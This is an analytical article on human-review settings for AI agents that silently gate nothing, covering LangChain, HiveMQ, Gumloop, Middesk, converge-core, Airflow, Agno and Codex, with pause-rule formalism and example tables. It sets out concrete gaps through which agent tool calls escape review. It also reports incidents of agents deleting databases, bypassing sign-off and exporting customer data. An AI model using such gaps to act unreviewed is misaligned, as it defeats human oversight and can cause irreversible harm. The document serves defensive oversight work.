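# Human-review settings that gate nothing: silent-default failures in AI agent oversight

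## How an approval gate works and how it can gate nothing

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching files, sending email or changing a database, as well as writing text. To act, the model produces a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with particular arguments, and the software around the model runs the function. Because the request and its execution are separate steps, a developer can put a check between them. An approval gate is a check that holds a tool call until a person approves or rejects it. Vendors usually market this as "human-in-the-loop" review.

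Developers build gates because an agent can do damage faster than anyone can react. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, describes a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. A pause before the deletion might have prevented the loss, which happened too fast for someone watching the agent to stop. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds agent models, reports that most production systems have some such intervention point and that operators can adjust, by task, tool and company policy, how much the agent does alone.

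Because of that freedom, an operator can turn human review on while the rules that determine when the agent pauses still allow every action. The agent then runs exactly as it did before, and no error appears.

### From request to execution

In LangChain, a software framework for building agents, the developer adds a middleware component, code that sits between the model and its tools, and gives it a table that maps tool names to rules. (Descriptions of LangChain and the other products below follow their documentation in late 2026; vendors change such details often.) When the model responds, the middleware looks up each tool call in the table before any tool runs. A call that matches no rule, or whose rule has the value `False`, runs at once. A call that matches an active rule triggers an interrupt, which saves the agent's state and stops execution until a person decides. The reviewer can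 approve the call, edit its arguments, reject it with feedback or, if the tool exists only to ask the user a question, type the answer. From version 1.3.3, the developer can also attach a condition to a rule so that the middleware pauses only for certain arguments.

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a toolkit that checks whether a call needs approval when the call is about to execute. If the rule requires approval and nobody has decided yet, the toolkit records the call as pending instead of running it. At the end of the turn, it returns a list of all pending calls to the application, including calls by subordinate agents that the main agent has started.

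A pause is useful only if the agent can resume afterwards. inference.sh's *Human-in-the-Loop*, an agent-software vendor's introduction to the subject, says the wait can last minutes, hours or days, so the software has to save the interrupted work to storage. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for agents in large companies, lists what the record of a held call contains: the tool's name, its parameters, the entities those parameters refer to, and a risk assessment. On approval, the system reloads this record and resumes where it stopped, so that the approved call is the one that runs. OpenAI's saved state is broader and holds the approvals already given, usage figures, the application's own context data and any unfinished runs of subordinate agents.

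To resume a run, LangChain needs a storage component, called a checkpointer, and a thread identifier that ties the run to the right conversation. It also evaluates the rule's condition again when the agent resumes, so the condition must give the same result both times. If it is false the second time, the framework ignores the reviewer's answer and runs the tool, even if the reviewer rejected it.

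### Switch, policy and channel

In many products, human review consists of a switch, a policy and a channel, and one can work while another doesn't. Review can look much simpler to an operator. The code sample from inference.sh sets `human_in_the_loop=True`, adds the comment "that's it", and from then on tool calls pause. An operator who pictures review this way thinks of it as a single setting that is either on or off.

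The review switch turns the whole approval system on or off, but it doesn't determine which individual calls need approval. For example, in Polymech's code change *command auth has been relaxed by default*, from a third-party fork of the agent software ZeroClaw, the configuration has separate `enabled` and `level` fields, and a developer can set one without changing the other.

An approval policy is the set of rules that decides whether to allow each tool call, ask a person or refuse. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a program for running agents under such rules, defines the policy as a function that takes the tool, its arguments, the current state and the active rules, and returns ALLOW, PROMPT or DENY. Only PROMPT sends the call to a person. The program applies fixed safety checks first, then restrictions for the current run, the host application's rules, the rules of the chosen mode,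 and finally the tool's own marking. If no rule matches and the tool isn't marked as needing confirmation, the function returns ALLOW.

An operator doesn't have to write all of this out, because many products offer autonomy levels, each a name for a whole policy. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, documentation for an industrial data platform, lists "Autonomous", "Supervised" and "Controlled". ZeroClaw's *Autonomy Levels* lists `readonly`, `supervised` and `full`. At `full`, no call waits for approval, but forbidden file paths stay blocked and the agent's commands still run in a sandbox, a restricted environment.

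The channel carries the request to a reviewer and the answer back. In one arrangement AWS describes for Bedrock agents, the service returns the function's name and parameter values, and the customer's application has to show them to someone. ZeroClaw sends the request through the channel where the conversation began, for instance as buttons in Telegram or Slack, and denies it if nobody answers in time. HiveMQ lets the operator choose "Continue" for unanswered requests, and the agent then executes the action as if a person had approved it. Software can also answer requests, so a rule that requires approval does not guarantee that a person sees them. OpenAI's toolkit lets a developer answer certain requests in code, and *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a policy layer for agents that allows automatic approval.

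### The pause rule

The switch and the policy combine in a simple way. Let *a* be a tool call. Let S be true when the review switch is on, and let P(*a*) be true when the policy's answer for *a* is "ask". Then

pause(*a*) = S AND P(*a*)

Both conditions must hold. The channel does not appear in the rule, because it matters only once a pause has begun.

Let A be the set of all tool calls the agent can make, and suppose that P(*a*) is false for every *a* in A. With the switch off, pause(*a*) is false because S is false. With the switch on, pause(*a*) equals P(*a*), which is also false. No call waits in either case, so the agent behaves identically. This holds as long as the switch controls only pauses. If turning it on also activates rules that refuse certain calls, the agent's behaviour will change even though no call waits for review.

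A setting is inert if it changes no decision on any tool call the agent can make. The review switch S is therefore inert if, for every *a* in A, the decision on *a* is the same whether S is on or off. The definition covers all possible calls, including ones that rarely occur. For example, one sample rule in OpenAI's guide requires approval only when an email's subject includes the word "spam". An agent might run for months under that rule without a pause, but the rule is not inert, because an email with that word in its subject would still need approval. Whether a switch is inert also depends on the agent's tools. If a policy requires approval only for deletions, the switch is inert for an agent that cannot delete anything, until someone installs a deletion tool.

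An approval gate that never prompts can still be safe. In *Agentao*'s read-only mode, the software refuses every tool not marked read-only, so an agent may never prompt simply because there is little left to approve. The concern is a policy that never prompts because it allows actions automatically.

Formal guarantees about approval depend on P in the same way. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) covers agents that delegate work to other agents. It computes one approval flag for the whole chain of calls, as the logical OR of the approval conditions at each node, and proves from this that delegation cannot bypass human approval, since the chain requires approval if any node does. But the OR is false when every condition is false, so a chain of agents whose policies never require approval satisfies the theorem and never pauses.

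Suppose an office agent makes 200 tool calls in a day, of which 12 send an email, 3 delete a file, and 185 only read or search. The operator can choose between two levels: "autonomous", which allows every call, and "ask before writes", which requires approval for any call that sends, changes or deletes something.

| Review switch | Autonomy level | Calls for which the policy's answer is "ask" | Pauses |
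|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Autonomous | 0 | 0 |
| Off | Ask before writes | 15 | 0 |
| On | Autonomous | 0 | 0 |
| On | Ask before writes | 15 | 15 |

If an operator turns the review switch on but leaves the level at "autonomous", the agent still sends all 12 emails and deletes all 3 files, even though the settings page shows that human review is on. If the operator also changes the level, the gate holds back those 15 calls, which are 7.5 per cent of the day's total.

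### Why no error appears

Like other software, an approval gate can report an error when it cannot finish a step or receives a value it does not accept. Mastra, another framework for building agents, gives a "snapshot not found" error if the developer has configured no storage for paused runs. ZeroClaw will not load a configuration in which someone has written `read_only` instead of `readonly`. A policy that allows everything causes no such error, because its values are legal, its rules evaluate normally, and "allow" is a valid answer to every call.

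After that answer, nothing marks the call as unusual. In *Agentao*'s main loop, calls that the policy allows and calls that a person has approved go onto the same list for execution. The loop records each permission decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar three-way design that also records every decision, whether or not the action goes ahead. For the invented day at "autonomous", such a log would accurately show 200 "allow" entries and contain no warning, though someone who read it closely might wonder about the deletions.

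Operators are more likely to notice prompts than log entries, but an absence of prompts may only mean that the agent did nothing that day that needed a decision. LangChain presents fewer prompts as a benefit of conditional rules, since reviewers then see only the actions that need a decision. An empty queue is therefore consistent with both a well-tuned policy on an uneventful day and a policy that never triggers a review. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that the AI failures people most often overlook are the plausible ones, which resemble ordinary operation closely enough that organisations come to treat them as normal. An inert gate is a very clear example, because it behaves the same way as a working gate when no action needs review.

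Engineers who verify hardware and software have long known about this problem. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) discusses the specification that an acknowledgment must follow every request. A system that never produces a request satisfies it, and the checking tool reports success. Engineers call such a result vacuous. "Every call that needs approval waits for approval" has the same form, and an all-allow policy satisfies it vacuously because no call needs approval under it. By a common definition, a result is vacuous if part of the specification could be replaced with anything without affecting the result. Here, one could replace a careful reviewer with one who rejects everything, and the agent would still send its 12 emails.

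Gurfinkel and Chechik quote researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory, who reported that typically 20 per cent of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. The figure is not a rate for agent settings, but it suggests that professionals who specify systems routinely produce vacuous passes and find them only by checking for them.

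### Other ways oversight fails

An approval step can fail in several ways that superficially resemble an inert gate. Wang and colleagues list four: the agent skips the step, the step is missing for the one operation that matters, the agent inherits approval from the person the step should protect, or the step becomes a rubber stamp. These failures are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ.

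A reviewer who approves everything still receives the requests, unlike one behind an inert gate. In the invented example, the log would show 15 requests and 15 approvals, which someone could audit. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) attributes reflexive approval to "approval fatigue", the result of too many prompts. Reviewers who make an effort can still miss defects. In the experiment behind *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs without producing the piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and their confidence stayed flat across tasks while their success at finding defects varied substantially. Kasneci and Kasneci use the phrase "fictional human oversight" and warn that review is only nominal where reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. A tired reviewer needs fewer and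 better prompts, but an inert gate sends none, so its operator needs more.

Monitoring after the fact lets the agent act and then shows a person the result. Zhou and colleagues treat it as a separate pattern from approval before execution, and it is reasonable where the operator can undo the action. Where the action is irreversible, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls this "notification rather than control", and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs does not reliably catch agents' errors in any case. An operator who chooses monitoring knows that the agent will not wait for approval. Creatio's guide to its agent software, *Configure a HITL policy*, describes a choice between "Enforce" and "Observe". Under "Observe", the agent keeps running while the software records each occasion on which it would have asked a reviewer. An inert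 gate also lets the agent run without waiting, but the operator believes that review is in force, and there are no would-be requests to record.

In deliberate evasion, an agent, or an attacker who feeds it instructions, finds a way around a gate that would otherwise have stopped it. An inert gate requires no evasion because the agent submits each call to the policy, receives "allow" and proceeds within its rules. Some bypasses also involve no evident intent. Wang and colleagues report that in December 2025, Amazon's Kiro coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, bypassed the two-person sign-off for production changes and took an AWS service in mainland China offline for roughly 13 hours. In that case the gate did require a second person, and narrower permissions might have kept the agent from bypassing it. Narrower permissions also limit what an agent behind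 an inert gate can reach, but the calls they permit still go through without human review.

Operators often want a gate that covers only some actions. LangChain's own example holds file writes and database commands and lets reads through. A partial gate becomes a problem when its rules miss a consequential action. Wang and colleagues describe a financial services firm whose reconciliation agent exported 45,000 customer records after a request phrased as routine administration. The export went through no approval step, and the log recorded it only after the data had left. A partial gate still prompts the operator about other actions, so the operator sees it working and may be less likely to suspect a gap. An inert gate is the extreme case, a gate that covers no actions. Incident reports can't establish how common either kind is because, as Wang and colleagues note, they rarely document approval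 requirements consistently.

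## Permissive defaults and empty approval lists

An approval policy needs a default for tool calls that none of its rules mention. A permissive default allows these calls, so the agent pauses only for calls that someone has listed as needing approval. If an operator turns on review but leaves the list empty, the agent never pauses for review.

### LangChain's map of tool names

LangChain's middleware has a permissive default, which is to run any tool that has no rule. An argument named `interrupt_on` maps tool names to rules. According to LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, a rule can be `True` (pause, and accept any kind of answer), `False`, or an entry that specifies which answers a reviewer may give. The argument is mandatory in Python, so omitting it causes an error, but an empty map is valid.

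Supermodel Tools' *__init__()*, from a site that documents open-source code, reproduces the constructor from a version before 1.3.3. The constructor copies an entry from the map into an internal table if its value is `True` or if it is a fuller entry that names at least one permitted answer. It skips everything else. If the map is empty, the table stays empty and the constructor finishes normally. When the model later requests tools, the method in Supermodel Tools' *after_model()* looks up each tool's name in the table. If it finds none of them, it returns before reaching the code that pauses the agent, and the tools run.

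The lookup needs an exact match. If a developer writes `send_emial` for a tool named `send_email`, the table contains a rule for a tool that doesn't exist, and the real tool has no rule. The constructor can't detect the mistake because it receives only the table and a text prefix for approval messages, not the agent's list of tools. `create_agent`, which assembles the agent, receives both the tools and the middleware, so it could compare the names, but LangChain's guide doesn't mention such a check.

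A tool that a developer adds later, without editing the map, also runs unreviewed. LangChain's developers expect this. In Supermodel Tools' *test_human_in_the_loop.py*, one test creates a middleware with a rule for `test_tool`, passes it a call to `other_tool`, and requires the method to return nothing, which means no pause and no error. A misspelt entry and a new tool both leave the called tool's name missing from the map, so the test covers both cases. Changing the default from "allow" to "ask" would make this test fail.

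The middleware raises errors about reviewers' answers, but the checks behind those errors run only if the agent pauses. `after_model()` raises an error if the number of decisions differs from the number of held calls. Current versions also check the format of certain answers and, in some cases, whether the result of a rule's condition has changed by the time the agent resumes.

The office agent from the previous section sends 12 emails and deletes 3 files in a day. If its tools are named `send_email` and `delete_file`, different maps have these effects:

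| `interrupt_on` | Calls held for review | Emails and deletions that run unreviewed |
|---|---|---|
| `{}` | 0 | 12 emails, 3 deletions |
| `{"send_email": False, "delete_file": False}` | 0 | 12 emails, 3 deletions |
| `{"send_emial": True, "delete_files": True}` | 0 | 12 emails, 3 deletions |
| `{"send_email": True}` | 12 | 3 deletions |
| `{"send_email": True, "delete_file": True}` | 15 | None |

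The constructor can also drop a rule whose tool name is correct. In the Python code from before version 1.3.3, it ignores any fuller entry that lists no permitted answers. For example, if a developer wrote an entry for `delete_file` that contained only the description "Requires manager approval", the constructor would drop it, and deletions would run without waiting for approval.

LangChain's JavaScript package, in version 1.2.11, handles this mistake more safely. Its schema requires a list of permitted answers, and an empty list still causes a pause, although the software then rejects every answer the reviewer gives. The package is less strict in another way, because the whole `interruptOn` map is optional. A comment in the code says, "If the user omits the interruptOn config, we don't do anything." A developer can therefore add `humanInTheLoopMiddleware` without any settings and have an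 agent that never waits for a human.

Conditions on a rule can let calls through even when the tool is on the list. One sample in the guide pauses database queries unless they begin with `SELECT`, the command for reading data. If the database accepts several statements at once, a query could begin with `SELECT`, continue after a semicolon with `DELETE`, and run unreviewed. The sample does pause calls that lack the expected query argument, because the condition substitutes empty text, which doesn't begin with `SELECT`. But calls to a tool missing from the map still get no prompt.

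The permissive default is useful because agents often read much more than they write, and it lets a developer have some calls reviewed and others auto-approved. The message for the LangChain commit that reworked the middleware lists support for this mixture among the new features. A developer can get the same mixture from the opposite default. In Strands Agents' *strands.vended interventions.hitl*, the software asks for approval before running any tool that is neither allow-listed nor trusted.

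### New agents and new connectors

LangChain users write their approval lists in code. In products with a settings page, the vendor sets the defaults, and HiveMQ's and Gumloop's defaults allow everything.

A new HiveMQ agent "executes every action immediately and requests no approval" until someone configures its autonomy. Only agents that run under HiveMQ's orchestrator have this setting. The operator chooses a default lane, HiveMQ's term for an autonomy level, and can add exceptions for a stage of the agent's work or for a single action. The agent checks for a rule on the action, then for one on the stage, and uses the default lane if it finds neither, so the default also covers actions nobody anticipated. Setting the default lane to "Controlled" makes it restrictive, whereas LangChain's map can't have a restrictive default.

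HiveMQ also labels each kind of action with a risk tier. It recommends the Controlled lane for high and critical tiers, and tells operators never to relax it for critical actions. But the tier doesn't select the lane. It only appears as a badge when the operator picks an action, so on a new agent a critical action would still run without approval unless the operator acted on the badge.

Choosing "Supervised" makes the agent pause for review, but the default feedback timeout is five minutes and the default timeout action is "Continue", so an unanswered action runs after five minutes. If the office agent ran in this lane overnight with nobody on duty, it would raise 15 requests, wait five minutes on each, then send all 12 emails and delete all 3 files. A reviewer on duty could have stopped any of these actions, and the requests would be visible the next morning, but while nobody is watching,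 the setting only delays the actions. HiveMQ warns that requests can expire outside staffed hours before anyone sees them, and advises using a short timeout with "Continue" only for actions that can tolerate running without approval.

HiveMQ's account of the Controlled lane is inconsistent. In its description of the lanes, HiveMQ states that a controlled action does not run if nobody answers. But under its timeout rules, which cover both lanes, the agent checks for a timeout action on the individual action, then on the lane, then for the agent as a whole, and if it finds none, it uses the built-in "Continue". The lane's timeout action is optional, so an operator who selects "Controlled" and leaves that field empty can't be sure whether silence blocks the action. HiveMQ recommends setting the field to "Reject", which removes the doubt.

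Gumloop's *Human in the loop* describes the approval settings in a service for building workplace agents. Each connector, which links an agent to an outside application such as Gmail or GitHub, has its own setting. The default, "Always allow", lets the agent use every tool from that application without asking. An operator can instead make the agent ask each time, make it ask only for writes and deletes, block the connector's tools, or set each tool separately. Gumloop calls "Ask for writes/deletes" "a great default for most apps", but an operator has to select it.

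Gumloop's approval setting applies to each connector separately, so requiring review on one application does not require it on the next. If an operator sets Gmail to ask and then connects Slack, Slack starts at "Always allow". Gumloop is more cautious within a connector set to "Ask for writes/deletes", where operations of unknown risk require approval. Gumloop also promises that the agent "never executes a gated tool call without your explicit go-ahead". At "Always allow", the connector's setting gates no calls, so the promise covers none of them unless the operator has added a separate conditional rule.

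A Gumloop approval list can also shrink with use. Each approval card has a checkbox labelled "Don't ask again for this tool". If a reviewer ticks it before approving, Gumloop saves the preference on the agent for later calls. An operator can usually reverse this in the connector's tool settings, but Gumloop currently has no way to turn requests back on for one built-in tool, Manage Artifact. A reviewer who ticks the box whenever a request looks routine could gradually empty a list that was complete at the start, even if each choice was deliberate and reasonable.

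### Thresholds as lists

Some products use a confidence score instead of a name to decide what needs review. Middesk, which sells business-verification software, offers two modes for its agents' findings in its *Interrupt policy*. In manual review, every finding waits for a person. With "Auto-apply above threshold", findings whose scores meet a threshold between 0 and 1 apply automatically, and the rest wait.

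Let *c*(*f*) be the confidence score of a finding *f*, and let *t* be the threshold. A person reviews *f* if

*c*(*f*) < *t*

The threshold therefore puts every finding with a score below *t* on the list for review. At *t* = 0.8, a finding with a score of 0.7 is on the list and one with 0.9 is not. At *t* = 0 the list is empty, because no score is below 0, and Middesk states that every scored finding then applies automatically. An operator might mistakenly take 0 to mean that the software may approve nothing by itself. Even *t* = 1 doesn't guarantee manual review of every finding, because a score of exactly 1 still meets the threshold.

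Middesk's agents normally pause, so this can happen only after someone selects the automatic mode for an agent. If that agent is an orchestrator, which directs other agents, they inherit the mode unless the operator sets them differently. Requests for document uploads always wait for a person, so at a threshold of 0 the operator may keep receiving requests even though no scored finding needs approval.

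In converge-core, a software library, agents submit proposals to an engine. Its approval code, Reflective Labs' *hitl.rs* (version 3.7.3), pauses a proposal for approval if its type is on one list, the agent that made it is on another, or its confidence score is below an optional threshold. If both lists are empty and no threshold is set, no proposal is paused. The developers intended this, as one of their tests, `no_conditions_means_no_gating`, builds such a policy and checks that a proposal with a confidence of 0.5 needs no approval.

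The library also has a ready-made policy named `gate_all`, which the code comments describe as the strictest. It leaves both lists empty and sets the threshold to 1.0, on the stated assumption that this covers every score. But the code requires approval only when the score is *less than* the threshold, so a proposal with a score of exactly 1.0 matches neither list and passes without review. The policy's test, `gate_all_catches_everything`, uses only a score of 0.99, so it doesn't detect this case.

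| Policy in converge-core | Score 0.50 | Score 0.99 | Score 1.00 | No score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty lists, no threshold | No pause | No pause | No pause | No pause |
| Empty lists, threshold 0 | No pause | No pause | No pause | Pause |
| Empty lists, threshold 0.8 | Pause | No pause | No pause | Pause |
| `gate_all` (threshold 1.0) | Pause | Pause | No pause | Pause |

Unless another part of the library rejects a score of 1.0, how much the gap matters depends on how often agents report one. A language model may rarely do so, but a component that applies a fixed rule could reasonably report complete certainty. Rounding can also produce a 1.0, because the library compares scores as 32-bit numbers, which turns 0.99999999 into exactly 1.0. The proposals that escape `gate_all` are the ones with the highest reported confidence, and they can still be wrong.

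Other parts of the design are cautious. If a threshold exists and a proposal has no score, the engine pauses. If nobody answers, it rejects the proposal after 30 minutes by default, the opposite of HiveMQ's built-in choice. The list of proposal types draws on a fixed set, so the compiler rejects any type that doesn't exist. The list of agent names accepts free text, so a misspelt name matches no agent and causes no error, as in LangChain's map.

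The products also differ in what they record when no review happens. When the software resolves an interruption automatically, Middesk records that, so anyone reading the history can see that no person took part. converge-core has approval events for requests, approvals, rejections and timeouts, but none for a proposal that matched no condition. An empty policy therefore produces an empty approval history, which looks the same as the history of an agent that has made no proposals.

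### Settings that review something else

A setting can have "review" or "approval" in its name without requiring review of an agent's tool calls. One example is `enable_hitl_review` in Apache Airflow, open-source software that schedules and runs data-processing jobs. Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Review For Agentic Operators*, which covers version 0.1.0 of an AI add-on, describes the setting as off by default. When a developer turns it on, the agent produces its output, and the job then waits for a reviewer to approve it, reject it or ask for changes. The reviewer can see up to five versions by default and has no time limit unless the developer sets one. A rejection or timeout ends the task with an error, so the job does not pass on unapproved output.

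The agent's tools have already run by the time the reviewer sees the output. Airflow's developers say they keep the agent's process running during review because it holds the message history and tool results, which would otherwise need saving and restoring. Their sample agent is asked to summarise sales data and has access to a Postgres database, so any queries it runs for the summary finish before the review starts.

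For that job, reviewing the output is sensible, since the likely harm is a wrong summary. Output review would not be enough for an agent that could also change database records. Rejecting the output would withhold the summary but not reverse the changes, and requesting revisions could lead the agent to use its tools again. `enable_hitl_review` therefore gates the output, but it does not gate tool calls on the first pass.

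Two settings in products described above have a similar limit. HiveMQ lets an operator request feedback on an agent's reasoning before the agent plans any actions, but the agent continues its current cycle and uses the answer only in later reasoning. Gumloop's "Ask Question" ability, which has its own on/off switch, lets the agent ask the user for missing information, such as which template to use, but does not affect which tool calls need approval.

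Cressler (2026), in *How to add human-in-the-loop controls to AI agents*, describes two types of approval in Agno, a framework for building agents. A developer marks a tool with `@approval` and chooses the type. With `type="required"`, the tool waits until an administrator decides. With `type="audit"`, it runs immediately, without waiting for a decision, and the software creates a record for compliance. Cressler's example of an audited tool exports customer data. As in the financial services incident from the previous section, the data could leave before anyone saw the record.

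Cressler states clearly that the audit type does not block, and a compliance team may want that for low-risk actions. But the audit type could mislead people who did not write the code. Someone who counts a project's protected tools by searching for `@approval` would include the audited ones unless they also checked the type.

Agno's ordinary confirmation setting can also depend on a list of names. For tools that come from an outside server, the developer writes the names into `requires_confirmation_tools` before Agno has loaded the tools. Agno therefore can't check the names for misspellings until the tools load, and Cressler doesn't mention any such check.

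### Defaults compared

In the table below, "none described" means the vendor's documentation doesn't mention a warning, though the product may still show one. The entries for HiveMQ, Gumloop and Middesk are based on their documentation as of late 2026.

| Product | Default | What the switch or setting alone changes | Warning when nothing needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, Python | Tools without an entry run | Nothing, if the map is empty or matches no tool | None in the constructor or decision code from before 1.3.3 |
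| LangChain, JavaScript 1.2.11 | Tools without an entry run, and the map is optional | Nothing, if the developer supplies no map | None in the middleware code |
| HiveMQ | A new agent runs every action | "Supervised" adds a wait, by default five minutes, after which the action runs if nobody answers | None described, but a badge shows each action's risk tier |
| Gumloop | "Always allow" on each connector | A stricter setting affects only the connector where the operator makes it | None described |
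| Middesk | Findings wait for review | Automatic mode with a threshold of 0 applies every scored finding | None described, but the history records automatic resolutions |
| Reflective Labs, converge-core 3.7.3 | A policy with no conditions pauses nothing | Nothing, if both lists are empty and there is no threshold | None in the approval code, and a test expects this result |
| Apache Airflow, AI add-on 0.1.0 | Output review is off | Output waits for a reviewer after the tools have run | None described |
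| Cressler, on Agno | Tools run unless the developer marks them for confirmation or approval | The "audit" type adds a record and no pause | None described |

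## When one setting cancels another

An approval rule can cover many kinds of action and still never pause the agent. Some rules require approval only when an action would cross a boundary, such as the edge of a project folder or a limit on network access. If another setting removes the boundary, no action can cross it, so the rule never applies. An operator may have good reasons for each setting and not notice that one cancels the other.

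In the notation of the first section, let W be the set of tool calls that the boundary permits. A conditional rule requires approval for a call *a* when

P(*a*) = (*a* is not in W)

Widening W can only reduce the number of pauses. If W grows to contain every call the agent can make, P(*a*) is false for all of them and the review switch has no effect. The approval rule still looks the same, because W belongs to a different setting.

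### Codex's sandbox and approval policy

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control. `sandbox_mode` limits what commands can reach, and `approval_policy` determines when Codex must stop for approval.

OpenAI's *Sandbox* defines three modes. In `read-only`, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In `workspace-write`, the usual mode for local work, it can also edit files in the project folder and run routine commands there. `danger-full-access` removes the limits on file and network access.

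Under the `on-request` policy, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and pauses when it needs to go beyond it. Under `never`, it doesn't pause at all. Under a third policy, `untrusted`, which OpenAI retired in August 2026, Codex paused before any command not on a list of known-safe ones. The `granular` form keeps some categories of prompt and automatically rejects requests in the others.

Suppose a coding agent needs to run 100 shell commands in a day. Of these, 60 only read files and are on the known-safe list, 30 write files in the project folder, 6 use the network, and 4 write files elsewhere. Suppose also that the agent requests permission whenever the sandbox would block a command, and that a reviewer answers each request separately. The settings then combine as follows:

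| Sandbox mode | `untrusted` (now retired) | `on-request` | `never` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | 40 prompts | 40 prompts | No prompts, 40 commands blocked |
| `workspace-write` | 40 prompts | 10 prompts | No prompts, 10 commands blocked |
| `danger-full-access` | 40 prompts | No prompts, all 100 run | No prompts, all 100 run |

Four cells have no prompts, but their effects differ. With `never` and a working sandbox, the sandbox blocks the commands that would otherwise need approval. With `danger-full-access`, the 40 commands that write files or use the network run without review under `on-request`, just as they do under `never`.

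### "On-request" with full access

The bottom middle cell is partly an inference, because OpenAI's table of common combinations doesn't include `on-request` with `danger-full-access`. OpenAI uses "full access" for `danger-full-access` with `never`.

Developers can easily end up with the unlisted pair. Some Docker containers can't run Codex's Linux sandbox, and for these OpenAI recommends starting Codex with `--sandbox danger-full-access` so that the container provides the isolation. A developer who does this and leaves the policy at `on-request` has the pair. OpenAI also recommends the flag to anyone who needs Codex to run commands with network access "without approval prompts". This suggests that the flag is enough by itself to stop the prompts, but the sentence comes from a passage about `never`, so it could assume that policy.

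The source code of a 2025 fork of Codex is more explicit. docs.rs, a Rust documentation site, reproduces the function that decides whether a command needs approval. The function allows any command that is on the known-safe list or that the user has already approved in that session. For other commands, it looks up the approval policy and sandbox mode as a pair. For `on-request` with either of the restricted modes, it prompts the user if the model has requested extra permissions, and otherwise runs the command in the sandbox. For `on-request` with `danger-full-access`, it returns "auto-approve" without checking whether the model requested extra permissions.

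File edits go through a second function, which treats every path as writable under full access and so approves the edit. At the time, this function prompted on platforms where Codex had no sandbox of its own. A later code change, *Auto-approve DangerFullAccess patches on non-sandboxed platforms*, removed that prompt on the grounds that it "adds friction without additional safety". The developers evidently intended full access to mean automatic approval.

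The evidence for later versions is less direct. In *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, Crosley (2026) tested version 0.149.1 and studied its documentation. Crosley notes that OpenAI gives leaving the sandbox and using the network as examples of what triggers an `on-request` prompt, and concludes that `danger-full-access` removes both triggers. Crosley does not report running the two settings together. Codex also changes quickly, and Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 0.169.1 on 18 November.

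Some prompts probably survive. Crosley lists four kinds that don't depend on the sandbox:

- prompts from rules an operator has written for particular commands
- requests from tools on outside servers
- approvals for skills, which are packaged instructions and scripts
- explicit requests by the agent for more permissions

OpenAI also states that calls to an outside tool always need approval if the tool's own description marks it as destructive. According to *How do permissions work in Codex?*, an unofficial forum answer about newer code, Codex prompts before running commands it flags as potentially dangerous, such as `rm` (which deletes files), unless the policy is `never`.

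Under full access, `on-request` can therefore still pause some calls, but these exceptions cover little of a coding agent's ordinary work. If none of the 40 unreviewed commands in the example matches an exception, the developer sees no prompts that day. As with other partial gates, an occasional prompt could make it harder to notice that most commands run without review.

OpenAI describes no warning for this pair of settings. The startup warnings in *Sandbox* concern Linux machines where Codex can't set up its sandbox. The word "danger" in the mode's name is a warning about the missing sandbox, but not about the loss of most approval prompts. Crosley found that the `/status` command displays `on-request` as "Ask for approval". That label would be misleading if it also appears under full access, which Crosley did not test.

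### A condition that did not depend on the sandbox

The `untrusted` policy instead required approval for any command outside a set of known-safe commands. Changing the sandbox mode did not change that set, so the policy's column in the table shows 40 prompts in every row. A comment in the code explains that the user may have opted into full access but has also asked to approve untrusted commands.

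Before a June 2025 code change, *feat: add --dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox*, Codex's decision function approved every command under full access without checking the approval policy, so full access cancelled `untrusted` as well. The change made the function check both settings together. It also deleted a helper function that a developer had marked for removal because it "conflates sandbox policy and approval policy".

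The revised code still let full access cancel `on-failure`, a policy OpenAI has since deprecated. Under that policy, Codex ran a command in the sandbox and, if it failed, offered to retry it without the sandbox. Full access removed the sandbox, so Codex never made the offer.

OpenAI retired `untrusted` in version 0.149.0, and Crosley found that Codex now refuses to start if a configuration still contains it, with an error telling the user to remove it. Crosley recommends replacing `untrusted` with `on-request` and leaving the sandbox mode alone, but warns that this does not preserve the behaviour of `untrusted` with `danger-full-access`. In the example, the replacement would reduce 40 prompts to none. There is no sign that Codex reports an error when `on-request` is used with `danger-full-access`, although it mostly doesn't work in that mode and `untrusted` did.

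Operators who want prompts that don't depend on the sandbox can write command rules. Crosley gives one that pauses before every command beginning `git push`, which uploads code to a shared repository. If several rules match a command, Codex applies the strictest, so forbidding overrides prompting and prompting overrides allowing. But according to OpenAI, a rule matches only if its pattern is an exact prefix of the command. Git accepts options before `push`, so a command such as `git -C project push` would probably not match Crosley's rule. Like LangChain's map of tool names, a list of such rules also covers only what its author included.

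Rules can also remove a boundary, because a command that a rule allows runs outside the sandbox without a prompt. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises against allowing prefixes as broad as `python` or `curl`, since such rules often remove the boundary that approval is supposed to guard. A Python program can write files and use the network, so allowing every command that begins with `python` would let the agent do almost anything without review, even in `workspace-write`.

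### The Codex network proxy

Codex has another pair of settings that depend on each other, and in this case OpenAI documents how they interact. `network_access` determines whether commands in `workspace-write` can use the network, and `network_proxy` sends their traffic through a filter that permits only certain destinations. Both are off by default.

| `network_access` | `network_proxy` | Result |
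|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Commands have no network access |
| Off | On | Commands have no network access, and the proxy setting does nothing |
| On | Off | Commands can connect to any destination |
| On | On | Commands can connect only where the network policy permits |

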